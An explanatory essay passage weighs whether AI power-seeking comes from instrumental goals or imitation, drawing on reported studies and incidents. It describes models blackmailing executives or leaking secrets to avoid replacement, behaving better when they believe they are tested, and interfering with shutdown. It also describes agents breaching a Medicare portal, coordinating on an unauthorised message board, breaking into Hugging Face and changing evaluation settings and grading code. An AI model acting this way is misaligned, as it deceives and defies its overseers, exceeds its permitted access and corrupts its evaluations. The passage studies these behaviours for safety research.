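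In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. Many resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. They generally didn't when neither pressure was present, which suggests that the harmful acts were a means of staying in operation or protecting a goal. Nothing in the results suggests that the models wanted company executives' jobs.

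Imitation may have contributed, however, because the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller: an AI learns a compromising secret about the man who is about to replace it. The researchers acknowledged that the artificial setting might have made the harmful option unusually obvious. But one model blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that it was not only playing along with an obvious fiction, though it may have behaved better in the supposed tests because it thought that someone was watching.

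Other tests looked at whether models would let people switch them off. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from the research group Palisade, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, up to 97% of the time in some versions of the test. Some interfered even when instructed not to, but the rate depended heavily on the wording.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of these tests and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. This suggests that the models, like Russell's coffee robot, resisted in order to finish their task, and that confusing instructions contributed. Models in Palisade's tests also resisted more when the wording suggested that their survival was at stake. This could be imitation,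 since the wording didn't make staying on any more useful for the task.

Incidents outside such tests are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun them with one detail changed. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers this a mundane danger and thinks AI companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". He may be right about what companies should fix first, but a mundane break-in can also be power seeking in the instrumental sense, since an agent may gain access to a system because access helps with its task.

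In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

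That motive fits the instrumental account best. The agents took control of something that wasn't theirs because it promised information about their scores. METR's account of their motive gives no sign that they wanted authority over people or one another. Imitation may have affected how they took control, since a cybersecurity test encourages an agent to act like a hacker. But imitation doesn't explain why they cared so much about the scoring.

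The incident is also relevant to Pinker's 2019 remark that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The agents were far from taking over OpenAI, but they did take control of a small part of the lab for their own purposes.

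METR's finding doesn't settle whether the agents valued information about scoring only as a means. Training rewards high scores, so it could give agents a lasting desire to find out how they will be graded, much as natural selection may have given people a desire for rank. This desire would arise without competition for mates and without the builders intending it. Researchers could look for it by giving agents the full scoring rules at the start. Agents that wanted access only to learn the rules should then leave other people's computers alone, while agents with a more general desire for control might still try to break in.
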